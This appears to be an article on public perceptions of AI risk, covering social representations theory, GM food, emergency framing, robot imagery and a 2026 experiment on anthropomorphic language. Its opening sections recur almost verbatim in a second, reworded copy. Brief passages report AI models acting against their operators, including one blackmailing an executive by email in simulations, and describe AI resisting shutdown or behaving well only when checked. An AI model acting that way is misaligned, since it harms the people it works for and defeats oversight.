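# How the public understands AI risk, and what calling it an emergency does

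## How people make sense of an unfamiliar danger

Since the early 2020s, AI researchers, company heads and politicians have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Most people cannot inspect an AI system, and few will ever read the technical arguments, so they make sense of the danger with images and ideas they already have. Those who want to warn the public disagree about how to do it. Some would declare an emergency, while others would avoid the word, talk first about jobs and children, or stop mentioning extinction. The disagreement rests on what people picture when someone tells them that AI could end humanity, and whether that picture moves them to act.

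Researchers who speak of catastrophic AI risk mostly mean misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to do great harm, for instance to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who built it, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Existential risk is a narrower term for the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. A terrible pandemic from which humanity recovered would be catastrophic but not existential. Everyday harms are effects of AI that people can picture in their own lives, such as lost jobs or harm to children.

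### Moscovici's theory of social representations

In 1961 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici published a study of how the French public understood psychoanalysis. He used the term social representation for a shared, everyday understanding of something unfamiliar, which people build through conversation and the media. He adapted the idea from the sociologist Émile Durkheim's "collective representations", which a society holds as a whole. *On Serge Moscovici's 95th anniversary*, a history of the theory, describes how he changed Durkheim's idea by attributing representations to groups within a society and looking for their origin in how those groups communicate.

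The psychoanalysis study shows why the groups matter, since three publics understood the same theory differently. Catholic publications accepted part of Freud's theory by comparing analysis to confession, a practice their readers knew well, but rejected his writing about sexuality. The Communist press attacked psychoanalysis as its opponents' ideology. Urban liberal readers, who had no strong group identity to defend, treated it as one more interesting novelty, sometimes jokingly.

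Moscovici thought that fear drives people to turn the strange into something they know. De-Graft Aikins (2012), in *Familiarising the Unfamiliar*, quotes him on the "unbearable dread" of "losing customary landmarks". The idea predates his theory, and Wagoner, in *Making the Familiar Unfamiliar*, traces the phrase "making the unfamiliar familiar" back at least to a psychology textbook of 1908. *Familiarising the Unfamiliar* argues that Moscovici tied attachment to the familiar too closely to fear of the unfamiliar and overlooked more plausible motives. It draws on anthropological evidence about African communities that are open to unfamiliar things. If this is right, nobody should assume that a strange technology frightens people by default.

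Moscovici described two processes by which people build a representation. One is anchoring, which makes a new thing familiar by placing it in a category people already know. (This is unrelated to the anchoring bias in numerical estimates.) People, or the newspapers they read, pick a category the new thing seems to resemble, often just by giving it a name. They then expect it to behave like other members of the category and to have the same kinds of culprits and remedies. When people called AIDS a "gay plague", they put a new disease in an old category, plague, and blamed gay people for it.

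Objectification is turning an abstract idea into a concrete image, person or object. Nobody can see a rise in the planet's average temperature, for example, so people picture climate change through things they can see. *Social Representations of Threatening Phenomena* (Smith, O'Connor and Joffe, 2015) reviews interviews in which British people were asked about global warming. Melting ice dominated the answers, with vivid descriptions of icebergs crashing into the sea and polar bears struggling to survive. After a while, people take such an image for the thing itself, and it affects where they think the danger is. Polar ice is a long way from London, and most of the people in the study placed the effects of climate change overseas.

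Journalists do this as much as their readers do, which is why *Social Representations Theory. A New Theory for Media Research* (2011) proposes anchoring and objectification as tools for analysing news, using climate change coverage as its example. A group, or even one person, can also hold incompatible understandings of the same thing and draw on whichever suits the occasion. Moscovici's followers call this cognitive polyphasia and regard it as ordinary. For example, someone can think of AI as a handy tool when using a chatbot at work and as a future enemy when watching a film.

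### Themata: the opposed pairs underneath

Later theorists added an underlying layer of themata, which Marková (2015), in *On Thematic Concepts and Methodological (Epistemological) Themata*, defines as basic elements of thought that usually take the form of opposed pairs. Smith and colleagues give the example of the "gay plague", a representation organised around dirt and cleanliness, morality and immorality, and life and death. People rarely notice these pairs, but the pairs limit what they can argue about, since two people who disagree over whether a thing is clean or dirty both assume that cleanliness is the issue.

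Smith and colleagues examine one pair at length, self and other, and find it in how people think about climate change, earthquakes and new infectious diseases. People tend to place the danger, and the blame for it, with another group, in another country or in another time. Residents of Seattle and Osaka, both in earthquake zones, rated the threat to themselves as low compared with the threat to other countries. In three earthquake-prone areas of New Zealand, people thought others were more vulnerable than themselves, and this belief discouraged them from preparing. The psychologist David Uzzell described a related paradox in 2000. People judge a problem more serious when they think of it as global, but the same distance makes them feel less personally threatened.

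Blame used to fall mostly on the weak, such as sex workers and drug users in the early years of AIDS, but Smith and colleagues report that it now often falls on the powerful. When the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA spread in British hospitals, the public blamed government neglect and dishonest managers.

Much of this evidence comes from interview studies that Joffe herself ran with colleagues, though separate surveys also find that people think climate change threatens other places more than their own. There are exceptions to the pattern. Some Swedes said that "we" had destroyed the planet, and British people whose homes had flooded saw climate change as more threatening than other people did. The review covers only three risks and leaves open how common the self/other pair is elsewhere. It suggests the hypothesis that if people picture the danger from AI as distant, in time or in place, it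 may worry them without leading them to act.

### A worked example: genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food is an example of the whole process, and most people could not inspect this technology either. Engineers transfer genes into a crop plant, for example to help it resist insects. The result looks like any other tomato or soybean, so shoppers can judge it only by what other people say about it.

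Critics soon offered an anchor in the word "Frankenfoods", whose inventor likened agricultural scientists to Victor Frankenstein, the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel whose creature escapes his control. CASTAC (2025), a blog on the anthropology of science, recounts that plant geneticists, journalists, agricultural businesses and industry-sponsored groups rejected the label as inaccurate and fear-mongering, and cited evidence that the food was safe to eat. An anchor can be familiar without being comforting, and this one made a tomato seem strange by placing it in a well-known story that ends badly. Europeans had a second anchor in BSE, or mad cow disease, which had reached people through beef. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, suggests that BSE and other food scares had made the public more sensitive about what it ate.

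A survey question well known among researchers illustrates objectification. In the 1990s, the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes while genetically modified ones do. The statement is false, since every living plant has genes, but many respondents agreed with it. Surveys of scientific knowledge simply mark that answer wrong. In a 2002 article on what they called collective symbolic coping, the psychologists Wolfgang Wagner and Nicole Kronberger and the political scientist Franz Seifert argued that people who gave this answer pictured a gene as a foreign substance that someone had put into a clean tomato, much as one might inject a poison. They described a society coping with a new technology in four stages: people become aware of it, many different images circulate, a few images win out, and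 the technology becomes a normal part of life.

The contrast between natural and unnatural recurs throughout these reactions, and Gaskell's results show how widely people shared it. He analysed the 1999 Eurobarometer, a survey of 16,082 people across the EU, who said whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Only three patterns of answers were common. Supporters found the use worthwhile and safe, risk-tolerant supporters saw a risk and accepted it, and opponents rejected the use on all four questions. The share of each group that agreed with three statements about GM food was as follows.

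| Statement | Supporters | Risk-tolerant supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food threatens the natural order | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Even if it has benefits, it is fundamentally unnatural | 57% | 67% | 92% |
| I dread the idea of GM food | 31% | 41% | 84% |

More than half of the people who wanted to encourage GM food thought it fundamentally unnatural. The belief was widely shared and did not determine what people wanted done. People also meant different things by "unnatural". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *(un)natural* (2015) distinguishes five broad understandings of naturalness in public debates about science. Gaskell points to usefulness as the condition for support. Europeans accepted medicines made with modified bacteria, along with the risks, because they could see the benefit, but the first GM foods had no benefit that a shopper would notice.

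Support for GM food fell quickly between 1996 and 1999, and by more than opposition grew. As a share of everyone questioned, the two kinds of supporters together fell from 32% to 21%, while opponents rose from 20% to 24%. Among people who fitted one of the three patterns, opponents rose more sharply, from 39% to 53%, but by 1999 those people made up less than half of the sample. A large part of the public held no settled view.

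The press helped supply the images. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a cloned sheep. According to Gaskell, one British headline began triumphantly with "The World's first". Within a day the papers were using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three days the coverage was about eugenics and designer babies. Gaskell thinks such messages leave images in readers' minds, though he doesn't think readers simply absorb them. His survey cannot show how much those images mattered. He also mentions distrust of regulators, a lack of labels and the missing benefits, each of which could explain part of the opposition.

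### Frames, and how they differ from representations

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. This definition follows the best-known one, which the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993. A speaker can choose a frame and drop it the next day, whereas a public builds a representation over months or years, and no single speaker controls the outcome. The public may use a frame to build a representation, as it did with "Frankenfoods", or the frame may not catch on.

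Promoters of GM food tried two frames that failed. The first presented it as a way to feed the Third World. Gaskell notes that many people in rich countries did not find this credible, since they saw shops full of food every day, much of it imported from poorer countries. The second put GM food in a harmless category, traditional breeding. Some scientists argued that humans had been altering plants and animals for 10,000 years and that biotechnology only made the process quicker and more precise. Gaskell doubts that this could persuade many people once the subject was cloning, or moving genes from one species to another. Anyone who proposes a new way of talking about AI faces the same difficulty, because the public already has [images of AI](#) to compare it with.

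## How people make sense of an unfamiliar danger

Since the early 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company heads and politicians have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Most people who hear the warning cannot inspect an AI system, and few will ever read the technical arguments, so they make sense of the danger with images and ideas they already have. Those who want to warn the public disagree about how to do it. Some would declare an emergency, while others would avoid the word, talk first about jobs and children, or stop mentioning extinction. The underlying questions are what people picture when someone tells them that AI could end humanity, and whether that picture moves them to act.

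Researchers who speak of catastrophic AI risk mostly mean misuse or loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to do great harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who built it, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Existential risk is narrower and covers only human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A terrible pandemic from which humanity recovered would be catastrophic but not existential. Everyday harms are effects of AI that people can picture in their own lives, such as lost jobs or harm to children.

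### Moscovici's theory of social representations

In 1961 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici published a study of how the French public understood psychoanalysis. He used the term social representation for a shared, everyday understanding of something unfamiliar, which people build through conversation and the media. He adapted the idea from the sociologist Émile Durkheim's "collective representations," which a whole society shares. *On Serge Moscovici's 95th anniversary*, a history of the theory, describes how Moscovici changed Durkheim's idea by attributing representations to groups within a society and looking for their origin in how people communicate.

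The psychoanalysis study shows why the groups matter, since three of them understood the same theory differently. Catholic publications accepted part of Freud's theory by likening analysis to confession, which their readers knew well, but rejected what he had written about sexuality. The Communist press attacked psychoanalysis as an ideology of the other side. Urban liberal readers, who had no strong group identity to defend, treated it as another interesting novelty and sometimes joked about it.

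Moscovici thought that fear drives people to turn the strange into something they know. De-Graft Aikins (2012), in *Familiarising the Unfamiliar*, quotes him on the "unbearable dread" of "losing customary landmarks". The idea is older than his theory. Wagoner, in *Making the Familiar Unfamiliar*, traces the phrase "making the unfamiliar familiar" back at least to a 1908 psychology textbook. De-Graft Aikins argues that Moscovici tied attachment to the familiar too closely to fear of the unfamiliar and overlooked more plausible motives, citing anthropological evidence about African communities that are open to unfamiliar things. If this is right, nobody should assume that a strange technology frightens people by default.

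Moscovici described two processes by which people build a representation. One is anchoring, which makes a new thing familiar by placing it in a category people already know. (Psychologists also use "anchoring" for an unrelated bias in numerical estimates.) People, or the newspapers they read, pick a category that the new thing seems to resemble, often simply by giving it a name. They then expect it to behave like other members of that category, and they carry over the usual culprits and remedies. When people called AIDS a "gay plague", they put a new disease in the old category of plague and blamed gay people for it.

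Objectification is turning an abstract idea into a concrete image, person or object. Climate change is an example, because nobody can see a rise in the planet's average temperature. *Social Representations of Threatening Phenomena* (Smith, O'Connor and Joffe, 2015) discusses a study of how British people pictured global warming. Melting ice dominated the answers, with vivid descriptions of icebergs crashing into the sea and polar bears struggling to survive. Over time, people mistake such an image for the thing itself, and it can then influence how they see the danger. Polar ice is a long way from London, and most of the people in the study placed the effects of climate change overseas.

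Journalists rely on anchoring and objectification as much as their readers do, which is why *Social Representations Theory. A New Theory for Media Research* (2011) proposes the two concepts as tools for analysing the media, with climate change as its example. One group, or one person, can also hold incompatible understandings of the same thing and draw on whichever suits the occasion. Moscovici's followers call this cognitive polyphasia and consider it ordinary. For example, someone can treat a chatbot as a handy office tool in the morning and think of AI as a future enemy at the cinema that evening.

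### Themata: the opposed pairs underneath

Later theorists added the idea of themata, which Marková (2015), in *On Thematic Concepts and Methodological (Epistemological) Themata*, defines as basic elements of thought that usually take the form of opposed pairs. Smith and colleagues give the example of the "gay plague", a representation organised around dirt and cleanliness, morality and immorality, and life and death. People rarely notice these pairs, but the pairs limit what there is to argue about, since two people who disagree over whether a thing is clean or dirty have already agreed that cleanliness is the issue.

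Smith and colleagues examine the pair of self and other at length, and find it in how people think about climate change, earthquakes and new infectious diseases. People tend to place the danger, and the blame for it, with another group, in another country or in another time. Residents of Seattle and Osaka, which both sit in earthquake zones, rated the threat to themselves as low compared with the threat to other countries. In three earthquake-prone areas of New Zealand, people thought others more vulnerable than themselves, and this belief discouraged them from preparing. The psychologist David Uzzell described a related paradox in 2000. People judge a problem more serious when they think of it as global, but the same distance makes them feel less threatened by it personally.

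Blame used to fall mostly on the weak, such as sex workers and drug users in the early years of AIDS. Smith and colleagues report that it now often falls on the powerful. When the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA spread in British hospitals, the public blamed government neglect and dishonest managers.

This evidence needs some care because much of it comes from Joffe's own studies with various colleagues, though separate surveys also find that people think of climate change as a greater threat to other places than to their own. There are exceptions to the pattern, such as some Swedes who said that "we" had destroyed the planet, and British people who had lived through flooding and saw climate change as more of a threat. The review covers three risks and leaves to future research how common the self/other pair is elsewhere. It suggests the hypothesis that if people picture the danger from AI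 as distant, in time or in place, they may worry about it without doing anything.

### A worked example: genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food, like AI, is a technology that most people could not inspect for themselves, and it shows the whole process of making sense of an unfamiliar danger. Engineers transfer genes into a crop plant, for example to help it resist insects. The resulting tomato or soybean looks like any other, so shoppers can rely only on what other people say about it.

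Critics soon offered an anchor in the word "Frankenfoods", whose inventor likened agricultural scientists to Victor Frankenstein, the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel whose creature escapes his control. According to CASTAC (2025), a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, plant geneticists, journalists, agricultural businesses and industry-sponsored groups rejected the label as inaccurate and fear-mongering, and cited evidence that the food was safe to eat. An anchor can be familiar without being comforting. Comparing a tomato to Frankenstein's creature makes it seem strange in a way people recognise, and those who know the novel expect the story to end badly. Europeans had a second, more immediate anchor in BSE, or mad cow disease, which had reached people through beef. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, suggests that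 BSE and other food scares had made the public more sensitive about what it ate.

A survey question that became well known among researchers illustrates objectification. In the 1990s the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes while genetically modified ones do. The statement is false, since every living plant has genes, but many respondents agreed with it. In a 2002 article on what they called collective symbolic coping, Wolfgang Wagner, Nicole Kronberger and Franz Seifert argued that the wrong answer reflects a picture of a gene as a foreign substance put into an otherwise clean tomato. They describe a society coping with a new technology in four stages: people become aware of it, many different images of it circulate, a few images come to dominate, and the technology becomes a normal part of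 life.

The contrast between natural and unnatural recurs throughout, and Gaskell's results show how widely people shared it. He analysed the 1999 Eurobarometer, which surveyed 16,082 people across the EU. Respondents said whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Only three patterns of answers were common. Supporters found the use worthwhile and safe, risk-tolerant supporters saw a risk and accepted it, and opponents judged the use negatively on all four questions. The share of each group that agreed with three statements about GM food was as follows.

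| Statement | Supporters | Risk-tolerant supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food threatens the natural order | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Even if it has benefits, it is fundamentally unnatural | 57% | 67% | 92% |
| I dread the idea of GM food | 31% | 41% | 84% |

More than half of the people who wanted to encourage GM food thought it fundamentally unnatural. That view was widely shared, and it did not determine what people wanted done. People also meant different things by "unnatural". The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *(un)natural* (2015) distinguishes five broad understandings of naturalness in public debates about science. According to Gaskell, support depended on usefulness. Europeans accepted medicines from modified bacteria, along with their risks, because they could see the benefit, whereas the first GM foods offered no benefit that a shopper would notice.

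Support for GM food fell quickly between 1996 and 1999, while opposition grew more slowly. Among everyone questioned, the two kinds of supporters together fell from 32% to 21%, and opponents rose from 20% to 24%. Among only those who fitted one of the three patterns, opponents rose from 39% to 53%, but this overstates the growth in opposition because by 1999 those people made up less than half of the sample.

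The press helped supply the images. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a cloned sheep. Gaskell reports that one British headline began triumphantly with "The World's first". Within a day papers were using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three days the coverage was about eugenics and designer babies. He thinks such coverage leaves images in people's minds, though he does not think readers simply absorb its messages. His survey cannot show how much those images mattered. Gaskell also mentions distrust of regulators, a lack of labels and the missing benefits, each of which could explain part of the opposition.

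### Frames, and how they differ from representations

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what should be done. This definition follows the best-known one, which the communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993. A speaker can adopt or drop a frame at will, but no single speaker controls a representation, which the public builds over months or years. A frame can contribute to a representation, as "Frankenfoods" did, or it can fail to catch on.

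The promoters of GM food had trouble with two ways of presenting it. They said it would feed the Third World, but Gaskell notes that many people in rich countries did not find this credible, since they saw shops full of food every day, much of it from poorer countries. Some scientists also tried to make GM food seem harmless by likening it to traditional breeding. They argued that humans had been doing the same thing for 10,000 years and that biotechnology only made the process quicker and more precise. Gaskell doubts that this could persuade many people once the subject was cloning, or moving genes from one species to another. Anyone who proposes a new way of talking about AI faces the same difficulty, because the public will judge it against the images of AI they already have.

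### The emergency frame

Emergency framing presents a danger as having four features: the threat is grave, there is little time to prevent it, it must take priority over other issues, and ordinary politics is too slow for it, so governments must take exceptional measures that they would not take in normal times. Someone who says that AI could end humanity in some distant decade and asks for more research funding is giving a warning without using an emergency frame. Someone who says that the danger may arrive within a few years, and that governments should set other business aside and legally halt the training of the most capable models, is using all four parts of the frame. Climate campaigners had used the frame, and argued over it, before anyone applied it to AI.

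In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory. A speaker makes what they call a securitizing move by declaring that something people value faces a threat to its existence, and claiming the right to break the normal rules because of it. The issue becomes a matter of security only if the audience accepts the move. They were wary of such moves succeeding, since emergency powers cut debate short, and generally preferred to keep issues within ordinary politics. The theory therefore separates whether people accept a declaration of emergency from whether their acceptance would be a good thing, two questions that are easy to confuse when the subject is AI.

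### Four levels of traction

Whether a message about AI risk works depends on whether the goal is awareness, concern, priority or action. Awareness means that people have heard of the danger and can say roughly what it is. Concern means that they say, when asked, that it worries them. Priority means that they put it ahead of other issues. Survey researchers call an issue's importance to people relative to other issues its salience, and they try to measure it by asking people to rank a list of problems or to name the most important one without being shown a list. Action means that people give time, money or a vote, or that a company or legislature changes course in response.

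A message can affect people at one level without reaching the next. Uzzell's paradox describes people who rate a global danger as very serious but don't feel that it concerns them, which makes them likely to worry about it without treating it as a priority. Companies can also act on public concern without evidence that the public considers it a priority. In Britain a small supermarket chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced that it would sell no products with GM ingredients. Other chains followed, which Gaskell attributes more to fear of losing customers to competitors than to safety. People in his focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that they had been right to worry. None of the questions he reports asked people to rank GM food against unemployment or crime, but the shops acted anyway because customers could refuse to buy it. People who worry about losing control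 of AI have no such simple way to refuse it, so their concern probably has to influence politics to have much effect.

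## The images and comparisons through which people understand AI risk

To find out what people picture when they hear "artificial intelligence", Gerakopoulou and Christakis (2025), in *A structural approach of the AI social representations. Robot humanizing technology?*, asked 249 undergraduates in Greece for the first words that came to mind. The students, who were all studying media and communication, each wrote down three to five words and briefly explained each one. The two researchers sorted the 1,022 words into six categories, first separately and then together. A third researcher sorted a sample and agreed with them about 90% of the time.

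### What Greek students associate with AI

The method rests on a theory by the psychologist Jean-Claude Abric, who held that a social representation has a stable core of widely shared ideas that give it its meaning, and a periphery of ideas that vary more from person to person and respond more to circumstances. To tell them apart, researchers measure how many words fall into a category and how early people wrote them. A word written first scores five points, a word written second scores four, and so on, and the category's score is the average. Categories above average on both measures belong to the core, and those below average on both belong to the periphery. The rest fall into what Gerakopoulou and Christakis call a grey area.

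| Category | Typical words | Share of all words | Score for order | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | computer, algorithm, ChatGPT | 33.1% | 3.64 | Core |
| Future | progress, innovation, the unknown | 18.6% | 3.27 | Core |
| Uses | speed, help, medicine | 17.4% | 2.94 | Grey area |
| Robot | robot, humanoids, science fiction | 13.8% | 3.94 | Grey area |
| Threats | fear, job loss, war | 11.1% | 2.75 | Periphery |
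| Human | mind, emotions, imagination | 6.1% | 3.06 | Periphery |

(In their abstract they list Uses as peripheral and Human as grey, but their counts and graph give the positions shown here.)

Students who mentioned robots did so early, typically as about their second word. Words about threats came later than any others and made up only about 11% of the total. Catastrophe must account for less than that, because the category includes "unemployment" and "misinformation" as well as "war" and "death". These students did not think of AI mainly as a danger. They also associated it with the future, and most of the words in that category were hopeful.

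The line between core and periphery is less firm than the table suggests. The score for Future is exactly the average, so slightly different answers could have moved it out of the core. Technology is such a broad category, covering both "Apple" and "Turing", that it was almost certain to rank first. Gerakopoulou and Christakis also used a convenience sample, approaching students before or after class. They chose media students because they expected this group to know more about AI than most people and to help shape AI's image in Greece. Other Greeks may well have different associations.

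Gerakopoulou and Christakis argue that robots play a special role in making AI familiar. Intelligence without a body is hard to picture, and a robot gives people both a known category to put it in (anchoring) and a tangible form (objectification). One student described a robot as "metal that takes 'life'". The researchers add that robots seem mortal in a way that software does not, because film audiences have watched them break and explode. They also complain that the students' answers contain no criticism of society and blame an alien "It" for conditions that people created. This may reflect the method more than the students, since a questionnaire that asks for five words is unlikely to draw out social criticism. Still, people can easily picture a robot without thinking of the company that built it.

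An older British survey suggests that Greek students are not alone in associating AI with robots. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports answers from 1,078 people, collected before ChatGPT existed. Of the 622 who answered a question about how they would describe AI to a friend, 42% gave a plausible description of computers doing things like learning or making decisions, while 25% mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, although the question had not asked how they felt, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". These figures count people, whereas the Greek ones count words, so comparing them cannot show whether robots have become more or less prominent. In the United States, a related 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, with "tools" and "thieves" in its title, asked people for metaphors for AI.

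### The stories behind the images

People told stories about intelligent machines long before any existed. The Royal Society's *AI narratives workshop findings* trace these stories back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus has handmaids made of gold. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

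Cave and Dihal identified four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear, in stories told in the English-speaking West. People hope to live much longer but fear becoming more machine than human. They hope that AI will free them from work but fear that it will make them redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then have no need of each other. They also hope that AI will give them power over their enemies but fear that it will turn on them. Each hope depends on people keeping control. For example, a machine that does all the work is welcome as long as people decide what it does and who benefits. These pairs may not describe what people in other parts of the world imagine.

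The British survey tested all eight ideas. The table shows the four fears, with the researchers' name for each. "Concerned" means a respondent chose one of the three most worried points on a ten-point scale, and "likely" means they chose one of the three highest points on a similar scale.

| Hope | Matching fear | Had heard of the fear | Concerned by it | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
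| Immortality | Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease | Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification | Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |

More people knew the story about redundancy than the story about an uprising, and slightly more thought it likely. Still, almost twice as many people thought the uprising likely (30%) as unlikely (16%), and about a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetime. But the survey described the uprising as AI enabling computers "to become more powerful than us", which is much milder than robots killing people. Someone could agree with that description while thinking of computers that beat people at chess. Cave and colleagues also admit that they worded Obsolescence and Alienation too similarly, as both mentioned relationships.

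Even the hopeful ideas worried people. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer life, excited more people than they concerned. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some blamed business for this. One person wrote, "Companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks."

### What the Terminator gets right and wrong

In October 2026 the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, for a report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. His main worry was losing his job, and he pictured self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 at all hours. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. The article doesn't include the question he was answering, so he may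 not have raised the film unprompted. In the British survey, only two people named it when explaining what AI is, while six named the much gentler *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. But they were explaining the technology rather than its dangers, and people may have the robots from *The Terminator* in mind without mentioning the film.

Theusch shows that one person can easily hold two pictures of AI. He pictured self-driving trucks on a road, with himself as the victim. About the robots, he could only say that he didn't know "where it's going to land" and that he had no way to control it.

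The film gets some of the researchers' concern right. It is about a machine that its makers can no longer control, and human survival is at stake. In the Terminator series, the computer system Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off, and researchers take seriously the possibility that an AI system would resist shutdown. Anyone who knows the plot already has a rough idea of what loss of control means.

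The film is misleading about intent. Skynet treats humanity as an enemy, but the researchers' argument does not require an AI system to hate anyone. Acquiring money, computing power and influence, and stopping people from interfering, would help a system achieve almost any ambitious goal. It could harm people simply because they were in the way. A listener who expects hatred will ask why a computer would want to kill us, and may stop worrying when nobody can name a motive.

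A story about hostile machines also leaves out the people who might misuse them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI makes humans more likely to start such a war, and that the familiar story of a machine launching the missiles distracts from this. Some armed robots do exist, as autonomous weapons that select and attack targets, but they are tools that armies deploy. Maas (2023) notes that military uses of AI extend far beyond these weapons, from logistics to cyberwarfare.

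The film's second problem is that its villain has a body. Software can do harm without one, by breaking into computers or by persuading and threatening people. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published simulations in which models from several developers acted against the companies they worked for. In one, Anthropic's own model, Claude, used only its access to email to threaten to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors. Cave and colleagues worry that people who imagine AI with a body will focus on "gun-toting killer robots" instead of biased algorithms. Their example is bias, but the point also applies to extinction, which doesn't require a robot either.

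Finally, people can see a robot coming, whereas a failing AI system might look normal until late, especially if it behaved well whenever someone was checking. Some researchers also describe a catastrophe with no single moment of attack, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock is enough to bring them down. This would be hard to film, and people expecting robots in the street would not recognise it.

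News coverage may reinforce the split between a distant danger from robots and a present danger from software. Gerakopoulou and Christakis describe a 2022 study by Crépel and Cardon, who analysed about 30,000 English-language articles on AI from 2015 to 2019. About 7% criticised AI's ethics or social effects, and these fell into two groups. Articles about robots described independent machines that threatened humanity in the distant future. Articles about algorithms described bias, surveillance and censorship as problems that affected particular groups of people and required laws. Chatbots fell into the algorithm group. This makes it harder to warn that the successors of today's chatbots could cause a catastrophe, because people must connect a product from the algorithm stories with an outcome from the robot stories.

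ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, advises its supporters to avoid robot imagery. Its guide *Talking to friends and the public* warns them against "sounding like you've been reading too much science fiction" and suggests that they start with what AI systems can already do. This is sensible if robot imagery makes listeners dismiss the subject. But it also means giving up the one image of losing control that nearly everyone knows, and ControlAI offers no test of whether the benefit outweighs that loss.

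### An experiment on describing AI as if it were human

Like the image of the robot, everyday statements that a model "thinks" or "wants" something liken AI to a person. Critics argue that this anthropomorphic language leads the public to overestimate AI and misjudge its risks. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes what readers believe.

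The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, an online platform for paid surveys, between January and May 2026, and excluded anyone who had studied computer science or taken a course on AI. Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of three articles totaling seven or eight pages, and then answered questions again. A reading test followed each article, and they dropped people who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right. This left 815 participants.

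The four main packets were neutral explainers, two about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version that described AI in human-like terms and a plainer one with the same content. For the plainer version, they replaced verbs associated with people and rewrote sentences so that AI became a tool somebody uses. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer one said this of "the mechanisms behind them".

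The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Hou and colleagues calculated 13 outcomes from the answers. They compared the two styles using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive and factors above 10 as strong evidence.

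People who read that a model "thinks" ended up with much the same opinions as people who read about its mechanisms. For language models and recommendation systems combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between about 4 and 9. It was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. Results for each subject alone were similar but weaker, favouring no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems, with the rest inconclusive.

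This is good evidence that a change of wording does little in a single sitting. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hearing for years that machines think, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also already had their own images of AI, and 89% had used a chatbot. Eight pages of carefully chosen verbs may not be enough to displace those images.

A fifth group of 97 people read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet, which contained unedited excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail simulations. One passage compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures "with the clock ticking". The researchers included this packet mainly to check that their method could detect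 a change of opinion, and it did. Their formal analysis compared this group's opinions only before and after reading, not with those of the other groups. The table adds the changes in the other four groups, on five-point scales.

| Measure | Change after Doomsday packet | Change after the four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
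| Humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

The clearest result is the fall in participants' belief that AI is good for society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. Participants answered the same question before and after. They also lost some confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The questions on that topic differed before and after, which could explain part of the change. But the neutral groups answered the same two sets of questions and their confidence rose, which makes this explanation less likely.

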